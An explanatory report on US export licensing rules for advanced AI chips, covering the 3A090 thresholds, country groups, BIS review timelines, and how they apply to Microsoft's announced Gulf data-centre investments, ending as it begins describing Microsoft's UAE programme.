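# US chip export licensing and Microsoft's Gulf AI data centres

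## What Microsoft has announced and who controls the chips

Export controls require a government's permission before certain goods leave a country. The United States has applied them since October 2022 to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), at first mainly to keep the chips out of China. A year later it extended them to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states, partly because it feared that chips would reach China through third countries. American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, still want to build data centres in the Gulf.

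In September 2026 Microsoft said it would spend more than $10 billion by 2030 on cloud computing and AI in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. Microsoft would send many of the chips to its own operations abroad, but it still needs authorisation from the US government, either a licence for a particular export or a standing permission that covers it.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules for commercial and dual-use goods, allowed approved recipients in the UAE to receive the chips without individual licences. In November it tightened the rules on Chinese companies that use such chips remotely. It is unclear how much these rules determine what gets built, because war, electricity, chip supply and politics can also delay a data centre.

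### The plan of 23 September 2026

Microsoft announced the plan at the United Nations General Assembly as a technology framework with the four countries, as Combs reported in *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia* (2026). Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, outlined it to Reuters the same day, in an interview carried in Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). The money would partly fund cloud and AI infrastructure and partly expand Microsoft's operations in the region. Gulf Daily News' *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) describes the sum as capital expenditure, which buys lasting things such as buildings and servers, and operating expenditure, which pays running costs such as salaries and electricity. Not all of the $10 billion would therefore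 go to construction.

Microsoft also plans to put more than $400 million into subsea and overland cables across the Middle East by 2030. ServerNews' *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the plan, treats this as money on top of the $10 billion. In *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, Warner (2026) says the cables are meant as backup connections and calls the whole plan "a drop in the bucket" beside global AI spending. In April 2026 Microsoft had also announced $10 billion for AI infrastructure in Japan alone.

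Smith's main theme was "digital resilience", which roughly means keeping a government's data and services available when a data centre or a cable fails. The war with Iran had made that urgent in the Gulf. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft was "sustaining all the investments we planned to make before this conflict started" and adding to them. This explains why Gulf governments would want to buy from Microsoft better than it explains why Microsoft would build there rather than somewhere more peaceful. Demand is a better explanation for Microsoft's choice. In an earlier post about the UAE, Microsoft estimated that 59.4% of the population used generative AI, the highest share in its own country ranking, and described its problem there as keeping pace with demand.

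Microsoft works with a state-linked or national AI company in three of the four countries. It bought a minority stake in Abu Dhabi's G42 for $1.5 billion in 2024, and Smith sits on G42's board. Smith said Microsoft had no plans to invest capital in the other two, Saudi Arabia's Humain and Qatar's Qai.

### How much of the money is new

A brief item on a Chinese technology news site, 钛媒体's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*, reports that the total includes $7.9 billion that Microsoft had already promised the UAE in 2025. On that reading, the amount beyond the earlier promise is

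$10.0 billion − $7.9 billion = $2.1 billion,

which would have to cover Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, plus anything extra in the UAE.

The $2.1 billion difference is a rough estimate. Microsoft gave both sums as minimums ("more than"), so the true difference could be much larger or somewhat smaller. The sums also cover different periods. The UAE money runs from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029, whereas Gulf Daily News reports that the new total runs "through 2030". If the new total covers all of 2030, it includes a fifth year of costs in the UAE. ServerNews splits the $7.9 billion into $5.5 billion for expanding cloud and AI infrastructure and $2.4 billion for operating costs and the cost of sales. The $2.4 billion comes to about $0.6 billion a year, so more than a quarter of the apparent $2.1 billion could be one more year of running what is already there. But if Microsoft started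 counting in September 2026, it had already spent some of the $7.9 billion, and the subtraction understates the sum left for new projects.

Unless the total is far above the stated minimum of $10 billion, most of the planned spending is for the UAE, the country for which BIS created the July 2026 exemption. The UAE's share would be 79% if the total were exactly $10 billion and about two thirds if it were $12 billion.

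### Microsoft's cloud regions in the Gulf

A cloud region in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, is a group of nearby data centres offered to customers as one location. A region may contain several availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network, so that a failure in one need not stop the others.

| Country | Region | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | UAE North (Dubai) and UAE Central (Abu Dhabi) | Open | Launched June 2019 |
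| Qatar | Qatar Central (Doha) | Open | Launched 2022 |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia East (Eastern Province) | Built; still "coming soon" on 28 November 2026 | Announced February 2023; construction complete 2024; due November 2026 |
| Kuwait | Not yet named | Planned | Intent announced 2025; no opening date |

*First Microsoft cloud regions in Middle East now available* (Lorimer, 2019) announced Microsoft's UAE regions, its first in the Middle East. For Kuwait, Microsoft has so far announced only an "intent to establish" a region.

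Saudi Arabia has waited longest for its Microsoft cloud region. Microsoft first announced the region at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft to launch Saudi cloud region*. On 31 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) confirmed that the region, with three availability zones, would open to customers in November. With two days of November left, *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), a blog post by the software company آيفينيكس, still listed the region as "coming soon". This is weak evidence of deeper trouble, because the source is a vendor's blog and a delay of days or weeks would not be unusual.

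The table is a poor guide to where controlled chips will go, because a region can serve email, databases and ordinary business software with few or no advanced AI chips. Middle East AI News linked the Saudi launch to "high-density computing", but Microsoft's press release about the region includes no figures for chips or electric power.

The September plan is no more specific. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could not provide a breakdown by country or project, and cited security as one reason. Neither the Reuters report nor the ServerNews summary includes a chip count or a capacity in megawatts, the usual measure of a data centre's size. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the plan how many controlled chips it involves or how many would need a licence.

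### Why AI data centres need these chips

Training and running an AI model consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations, two per parameter, to produce one fragment of a word, and an answer may run to hundreds of fragments. An ordinary processor has a few dozen versatile cores, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of simpler units that do the same kind of calculation at the same time. The A100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2020, can perform up to about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

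Memory matters as much as arithmetic. At two bytes each, the 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes. The larger version of the A100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this model needs at least three, which must constantly pass results to one another over fast links. The chips also read the parameters from memory repeatedly as the answer grows. An A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, compared with a few hundred for a typical server processor. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per fragment as answering questions, over trillions of fragments, which is why developers link tens of thousands of chips together.

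A company could use weaker chips, but it would need many more of them, and more buildings and electricity to run them. Newer chips are several times as powerful as an A100, so officials and analysts often count them in A100-equivalents, the number of A100s with the same computing power.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. US export rules can cover the chips even when they are made abroad, because the rules apply to goods inside the United States, to American-made goods wherever they are, and to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

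### What an export licence is

Those rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They mostly cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Most exports under the EAR need no licence application. Whether one does depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination, recipients and intended use. High-end AI chips and the servers that contain them, usually called advanced computing items, fall chiefly under entries 3A090 and 4A090 in the EAR's list of controlled goods.

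An export licence is written permission from BIS to export specific items, in a specific quantity, to specific parties. It usually comes with conditions, which can bind the holder long after the chips have arrived. A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR that lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if it meets the exception's terms. The exporter must be able to show afterwards that it met them. A company that exports without a required licence, or breaks a licence's conditions, risks criminal prosecution or a civil penalty that can reach twice the value of the transaction.

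### Purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user

A licence application has to name the parties to the transaction, and the EAR define each role separately.

- The purchaser is the party abroad that agrees to buy the item for delivery to the ultimate consignee.
- The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives the item. A freight agent that only passes it along does not count.
- The end user is the party abroad that receives the item and ultimately uses it.

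The purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user can be the same company or separate ones. Suppose a Microsoft subsidiary in Ireland orders servers, and a Microsoft subsidiary in the UAE takes delivery in Dubai and runs them. The Irish company is the purchaser, and the Emirati company is both ultimate consignee and end user. If a local partner instead takes delivery and keeps the servers in its own building for Microsoft to run, the partner may be the ultimate consignee, while Microsoft's subsidiary remains the end user. Partnerships like the one with G42 can therefore change which companies a licence application lists in these roles, even when Microsoft pays for every chip.

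If a bank in Riyadh rents time on those servers, it uses the chips without ever receiving them. Whether such a customer counts as an end user is a legal question. The answer matters a great deal because a cloud company may have thousands of customers, and the chips stay in the same rack whoever uses them.

### Why Microsoft needs permission to ship to itself

Under the EAR, sending an item out of the United States is an export even if no sale takes place. Microsoft therefore exports a server when it sends one of its own from Virginia to its own building in Dubai. Later moving that server from Dubai to Doha would be a reexport, and handing it to a different end user inside the UAE would be an in-country transfer. Each step may need its own authorisation.

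The rules are written this way because ownership gives limited protection once a chip is abroad. A data centre in Dubai is subject to Emirati law, and the local authorities have powers over it that American officials lack. Local staff and contractors may have access to the machines. US inspectors need the host country's cooperation to visit. BIS has the most control before the chip leaves, when it can still refuse the export or attach conditions to it.

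This is arguably too strict for a company like Microsoft. American courts can punish it directly and it has an enormous business to lose, so its chips seem much less likely to end up with a forbidden user than those held by a little-known reseller. Under the EAR, a licence exception based on this kind of reasoning covers exports of encryption products to the foreign subsidiaries of US companies in most of the world. BIS has been more cautious about advanced AI chips, and even its July 2026 exemption for the UAE depends on a list of approved recipients.

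## Working out whether a shipment needs a licence

An exporter has to check what the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Any one of these can create a licence requirement, and the exporter then needs a licence unless an exception applies. A chip going to a friendly country may need a licence because the buyer's parent company is Chinese, and an ordinary server may need one because the exporter knows it will be used to help design a missile.

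### What the chip is

The EAR measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip could theoretically perform each second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. The formula includes a 2 because engineers usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

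The A100's 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the figure in Nvidia's datasheet, already count multiplications and additions separately, so MacTOPS is 156:

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

The A100 works twice as fast at 8 bits, but its score is the same because 624 × 8 is also 4,992. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

Newer datasheets need more care. Nvidia's datasheet for the DGX B200, a server with eight B200 chips from a generation two steps after the A100's, gives 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 9,000 trillion per chip. But Nvidia reached that figure by assuming "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The EAR count only the speed without this shortcut, which is 4,500 trillion:

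4,500 × 8 = 36,000.

The B200 therefore scores 7.2 times as high as the A100, which is why one B200 counts as about seven A100-equivalents. An exporter who used the headline speed would get a score of 72,000 for the B200. This mistake makes no difference for a B200, which is far above every threshold, but it could make a much weaker chip appear to exceed one.

The thresholds also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The two main parts of entry 3A090 are:

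- **3A090.a**, the stronger chips: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b**, a weaker group: a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

A chip that Nvidia neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as one for video games, is outside both parts if its TPP is below 4,800.

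| Nvidia chip | Speed without sparsity (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 181 at 16 bits | 2,896 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither |

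The October 2022 rule covered a powerful chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. BIS responded a year later by dropping the link condition and adding density to the test, to catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP 32 points under the lower threshold. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence for China anyway. A chip just below the thresholds may therefore still need a licence, at least for China.

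For Gulf shipments, which part of 3A090 covers a chip matters more than the chip's exact score. In October 2023 BIS created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, under which most recipients in countries such as Saudi Arabia could receive 3A090.b chips without an individual licence. In April 2024 it moved the part covering those countries, which requires no advance notice to BIS, into a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized. Neither exception covered the data-centre chips in 3A090.a, the ones a company would want for a large AI data centre.

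BIS may still grant a licence for a chip with a high score. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications to export some chips to China case by case, if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the H200 as an example. The H200 still needs a licence for China because it scores more than three times the 3A090.a threshold.

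Exporters usually ship whole servers. A server containing a 3A090.a chip generally falls under entry 4A090.a, but most servers also encrypt data, and the EAR have separate entries for encryption products. Such a server may therefore be classified under 5A002.z, where the "z" marks a product that also contains a controlled chip. In June 2026 an exporter asked whether recent guidance covered these products too. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), so classifying a server as an encryption product does not exempt it from the chip rules.

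Since January 2025 the EAR's rules on foreign-made goods have covered 3A090 chips made anywhere in the world, if they have specified links to American technology. In November 2026 BIS withdrew most of the rule that introduced this worldwide coverage, but kept the coverage itself. Nvidia chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Riyadh need the same permission as chips shipped from Virginia.

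### Where the chip is going

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several at once. Four of the groups matter most here.

- **Group A** contains allies and members of international export control agreements. Its column A:5 lists the most favoured countries, such as Japan and Germany, and A:6 lists some other partners, such as Israel and Taiwan.
- **Group B** is a large group whose members can receive many less sensitive goods under licence exceptions.
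- **Group D** contains countries of concern, with a column for each reason: national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and a US arms embargo (D:5). China is in D:5.
- **Group E** contains countries under the broadest US restrictions, such as Iran and Cuba.

Under the basic rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced computing items to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, so the basic rule does not require a licence for shipments there.

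| Country | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | B, D:3, D:4 | A:5, B | A:5, B |
| Saudi Arabia | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 |
| Qatar | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 |
| Kuwait | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 | B, D:3, D:4 |

The Gulf states fall under the chip controls because they are in D:4, the column for missile technology, where they were listed long before AI data centres became a concern. In 2023 BIS used an existing list of countries instead of making a new one for AI, so the groups are at best a rough guide to how likely a country is to let chips reach China.

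The UAE left country group D:4 and joined A:5 in July 2026, which would normally have ended the licence requirement. BIS kept the requirement anyway and exempted only the recipients on an approved list, Supplement No. 8. A country's groups are therefore only a first check, because BIS can set separate terms for a single country.

### How the destination rule reached its present form

The October 2022 controls covered exports to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) soon added Macau. BIS revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to ship to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including all four Gulf states. The accountancy network BDO counted 40 countries in the expansion in its *United States export control rules on semiconductors and advanced ICs*.

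In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips to every country, but left the narrower list of countries in place for 3A090.b chips. It softened the worldwide requirement with licence exceptions and quotas, based on how much BIS trusted each country. The top tier, which faced few limits, contained 18 close allies. Countries under arms embargoes were in the bottom tier, where BIS would normally refuse licences. Most of the world, including the four Gulf states, was in between.

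The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited Microsoft's Gulf plans in a way the present rules do not. A large American cloud company could have applied for a general authorisation to build abroad, but it would have had to keep at least half of its controlled computing power in the United States. It could have placed at most a quarter outside the top tier of countries, and at most 7% in any one middle-tier country. The number of chips Microsoft could install in the UAE would therefore have depended on how many it installed elsewhere.

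Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Covington says that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, but BIS left its text in the regulations. For the next 18 months, the written law required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere, but BIS enforced the requirement only for countries already covered before 2025. A company that sent a large order to Poland without a licence in late 2025 was relying on a promise by BIS not to punish it.

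BIS used this gap in July 2026, when it moved the UAE into A:5. That move took the UAE out of the set of countries where BIS was enforcing the requirement. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* sets out how BIS then handled the two parts of 3A090. For 3A090.b chips, BIS added the UAE by name to the list of destinations that require a licence. For 3A090.a chips, which are the most powerful, it left the text alone, although it had promised to abolish that rule. It announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement in the UAE, except for approved recipients.

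*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement when it took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Because of a presidential order on terminology, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but it covers the same kinds of chips. As an interim final rule, it took effect before BIS invited comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise it.

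Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security advisers, wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter that wants the rule changed may therefore have to persuade more than the agency that handles its licences.

For Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, the restored requirement changed little in practice. An exporter needed a licence to send B200 servers to Doha on 18 November and still needed one the next day. But the requirement now has a firmer legal basis, because BIS has to issue a new rule to remove D:4 countries from the regulation, whereas it could in principle have changed its enforcement policy with another announcement.

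The effect on the UAE is less clear. BIS removed the worldwide requirement it had relied on in July for 3A090.a chips, and the UAE is no longer in D:4. On their own, those two changes would let any recipient in the UAE receive the most powerful chips without a licence, while unapproved recipients would still need one for the weaker 3A090.b chips. BIS probably did not intend this, because the November rule's summary describes its new country requirements as additions to the existing ones and mentions no relaxation for the UAE. An exporter with an unapproved recipient there should assume that it needs a licence unless the amended section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) clearly exempts the shipment. The question matters less to Microsoft, which is on the approved list.

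### Five more countries and the exclusion for US companies

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced computing items sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it saw a higher than normal risk that chips sent there would be diverted to a party or country not authorised to have them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

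This requirement does not apply to chips for a company headquartered in the United States, or for a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security has published instructions for these reports, which it calls exclusion notes.

**The exclusion covers only the five added countries, not the Gulf.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule limits it to the licence requirement for "these five countries", and Morrison Foerster reads it the same way. Microsoft can't use it for shipments to Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait, which need a licence because those countries are in D:4.

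The results for Microsoft are odd. Suppose it wants to send identical B200 servers to its own subsidiaries in several countries after 19 November 2026, and neither the users nor the intended use raises a separate problem.

| Destination | Does Microsoft need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | No, if the exporter reports the shipment |
| UAE | No, if every end user is also an approved recipient |
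| Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait | Yes |
| Poland | No |

Microsoft can thus supply its own data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in Qatar, even though BIS has just singled out Malaysia for diversion risk. This is hard to justify if the main danger is that chips are diverted to China through little-known buyers, since Microsoft is the same company in both countries.

The difference may have more to do with how BIS built up the rules than with a judgement that Qatar is riskier. The five countries had no comparable requirement before November, so BIS could create one and exclude US companies from it in the same document. In the Gulf, BIS restored an older requirement that had no such exclusion.

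There is still a reasonable case for treating the Gulf more strictly. A licence gives BIS more control than a report of a shipment, because BIS can attach conditions to a particular data centre, such as rules about guards, staff and customers. BIS may want that control in a region at war, where state-linked companies are among Microsoft's main partners. But it dropped the individual licence requirement for the UAE, which Iran has also attacked, so war alone cannot explain why BIS treats the UAE differently from its neighbours.

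### Who receives the chip

Whether a shipment needs a licence can depend on the buyer's headquarters and ownership as well as its location. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced computing items to any company if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies wherever the chips are going. Suppose a data centre company in Frankfurt belongs to a holding company in Luxembourg, which belongs to a technology company in Shenzhen. An exporter needs a licence to send the Frankfurt company an A100, although Germany is in A:5.

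The AI Diffusion Rule made the headquarters test hard to find. In January 2025, BIS merged the test for the most powerful chips into a worldwide licence requirement, which already covered Chinese-owned companies in places like Frankfurt. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement four months later, some exporters could reasonably have concluded that the headquarters test no longer applied either.

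BIS corrected this reading in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. According to a legal briefing published by Mondaq, BIS said the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout, including for recipients in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had. It also pointed exporters to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which may be a sign of tougher enforcement, according to the briefing.

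Exporters had some reason to feel unfairly treated. For a year, BIS had left a rule on the books without enforcing it, while still enforcing an older requirement that it had moved. But a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries are an obvious way around a ban on shipments to China, and BIS had given no sign in May 2025 that it wanted to allow this again.

The headquarters test rarely decides whether an exporter needs a licence to send an advanced chip to Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait, because exports to those countries already require one. There, the test matters more to whether BIS will grant the licence. In the UAE, the test alone can decide whether a licence is needed. BIS wrote in July that approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override its separate restrictions on end users and end uses, so an approved company cannot use its status to pass chips freely to a Chinese-owned one.

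The exporter must also check the parties' names against US government lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names companies, research institutes and other organisations that BIS considers a security or foreign policy risk. Exporting to one of them can require a licence even for products that wouldn't otherwise need one.

For these checks, a supplier has to trace who owns the recipient as well as confirm its address and company registration. A holding company in a country with secretive ownership records can make that difficult. Microsoft has more work to do when the servers go to a local partner than when they go to one of its own subsidiaries, whose ownership it already knows.

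### What the chip is for

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports for certain uses, even when the goods are otherwise easy to export. These restrictions generally depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, and BIS can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out, for example by asking no questions after seeing clear warning signs.

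Some of these restrictions vary by country. In D:4 countries, they cover items for use in rockets or drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres. BIS stopped applying those D:4 restrictions to the UAE in July 2026, but they still apply to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. An ordinary server with no AI chips might normally go to Saudi Arabia without a licence, but it would need one if the supplier knew that engineers there would use it to design such a rocket or drone.

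Training AI models can also require a licence. In May 2025, on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned exporters about supplying chips to train models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. An exporter may need a licence if it knows the model will serve military intelligence or help develop weapons of mass destruction. Covington notes that the warning also covers Americans who support or provide services for such training. An American engineer working for a cloud company in the Gulf could therefore need authorisation without shipping anything.

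This test is hard to apply because one model can have many uses. A model that a Chinese company trains to write software might later help an intelligence agency find weaknesses in computer networks, and a cloud provider would have little chance of knowing that in advance. In November 2026 BIS added a broader control that applies without proof of a military purpose. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to these companies, with an exception for commercial recommendation systems.

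Whether a licence is needed can change after the chips arrive. A Saudi data centre might start with only local banks as customers and later offer most of its capacity to a Chinese AI company. Under the November rule, the owner or operator could then need a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export and the servers never move.

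## Getting a licence, and how Microsoft got its first ones for the UAE

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS through an online system called SNAP-R. The exporter must hold the licence itself and is responsible to BIS for how it is used. The exporter may be Microsoft, when Microsoft ships its own servers, or a supplier such as Nvidia, when the supplier sells to a foreign company. Until July 2026, Microsoft needed licences to send its most powerful chips to the UAE. It got its first licences under President Biden and more under President Trump.

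### What the application must contain

The form's instructions, in eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, require the name and full street address of the applicant, the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and every separate end user. The applicant lists each model with its technical description, control list entry, quantity and price. It must also describe in detail what the recipient will do with the goods. BIS does not accept vague answers such as "research" or "manufacturing".

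The street address matters for a company planning several years ahead. Microsoft cannot complete a licence application until it knows where the servers will go and which company will receive them, though it can announce $10 billion for four countries before choosing any sites.

### Who reviews it, and how long they have

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* (part 750 of the EAR) sets the timetable. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, ask for missing information, return it because no licence is needed, or refer it to other departments.

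The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application. Defense concentrates on goods controlled for national security or regional stability, and regional stability is one reason the EAR control advanced AI chips. Energy looks mainly for nuclear risks. State chairs a group on missile technology that also reviews ordinary goods bound for countries of missile concern, which could include Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite a legal basis, and BIS treats one that misses the deadline as having no objection.

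When the departments disagree, the case goes up through three committees.

| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | None | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 | None | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 5 | 90 |

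The stages add up to 90 days, the legal limit for BIS to settle an application or refer it to the President. Few cases are likely to reach the President, because a Senate-confirmed official (or someone acting in that post) must sign an appeal from the Operating Committee, and the head of a department must sign an appeal from the next committee.

An application can also take much longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or considers proposed conditions. It can stop too while US officials check the recipient abroad or ask the host government for assurances about how the goods will be used. An application for a large Gulf data centre could easily involve several of these pauses, so it might stay open for most of a year without BIS missing the deadline. If BIS does miss it, the applicant still has no licence, because the regulations do not provide for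 automatic approval.

The Bureau of Industry and Security rarely carries out checks abroad before deciding on a licence. It completed 54 worldwide in fiscal 2025, compared with 1,786 checks after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. So for most applications, officials judge the recipient from documents and intelligence.

If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant why, as far as secrecy allows, and what changes might get the application approved. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

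### What a licence fixes

A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and dollar value. Suppose BIS allows Microsoft to send 1,000 servers worth $400 million to its subsidiary in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft cannot send a 1,001st server, even if prices fall and the total stays below $400 million. If prices rise, the 1,000 servers can normally exceed the licensed value by up to 10%, for a total of $440 million. Microsoft cannot transfer any of the servers to G42 unless the licence names G42 as an end user or BIS gives a new authorisation.

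Microsoft does not normally need a replacement licence if the Abu Dhabi subsidiary changes its address within the UAE, but BIS can impose a condition that ties the chips to one building. Most of the substance of an AI chip licence is in its conditions, which Microsoft must pass on in writing to the companies they bind.

A licence usually lasts four years, and BIS can extend it for a multi-year project. BIS can change, suspend or revoke a licence at any time without notice, and can order back a shipment already in transit. A company that has built a data centre for licensed chips therefore faces political risk until the last server arrives.

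If goods later become eligible for export without a licence, or under a licence exception, the exporter and recipient are no longer bound by any licence conditions that would not apply to such an export. BIS's July 2026 exemption for approved UAE recipients may therefore have released Microsoft from some of the terms on chips it had already installed, though the exemption has its own terms.

### How long BIS takes now

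The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress that it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. In fiscal 2023 the average was 38 days, and BIS refused only 2% of 37,943 applications, Marine Link reported. BIS puts the average for 2024 at 60 days, so nearly all of the increase came before President Trump returned to office. Senator Elizabeth Warren nonetheless blamed the agency's present leadership for the slowdown in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, and asked whether the two lower dispute committees still met regularly.

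The average is a poor guide to how long AI chip applications take, because it covers everything BIS licenses, including firearms and drilling equipment. It also leaves out pending applications, so one that has waited a year does not raise the average until BIS closes it.

Surveys of technology companies suggest much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, drew on answers from 31 exporters in early 2026. Of those who gave review times, 56% reported an average of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported an average within the legal limit. Trade associations that want faster licensing distributed the survey, and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer it. Most respondents sell to China, and several suspected that BIS's leadership was holding back applications to export there. The seven companies for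 which China was not a main market reported a median of 135 days, compared with 210 for the others. Seven companies are too few to put much weight on, but 135 days is probably the better guide to a Gulf application.

The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years, but it is about trade with China.

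Staff losses explain part of the slowdown. BIS's licensing unit had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees by April 2026, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report. Early in 2025, BIS also told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause lasted months. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the agency's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog, and pointed to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. The fall in applications helps explain why BIS processed fewer of them, but not why each one took longer, since a shorter queue should move faster.

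Investment terms further complicate Gulf applications, because officials have to negotiate them case by case. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras received permission in 2025 to ship to the UAE and Saudi Arabia on terms that required dollar-for-dollar matching investment in the United States. In April 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives to speed up processing.

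### Microsoft's $15.2 billion UAE programme

Microsoft's UAE project is the best-documented case of a large cloud company getting US chip export licences for the Gulf. In a post on 3 November 2025, Microsoft said it would put $15.2 billion into the country between 2023 and the end of 2029.

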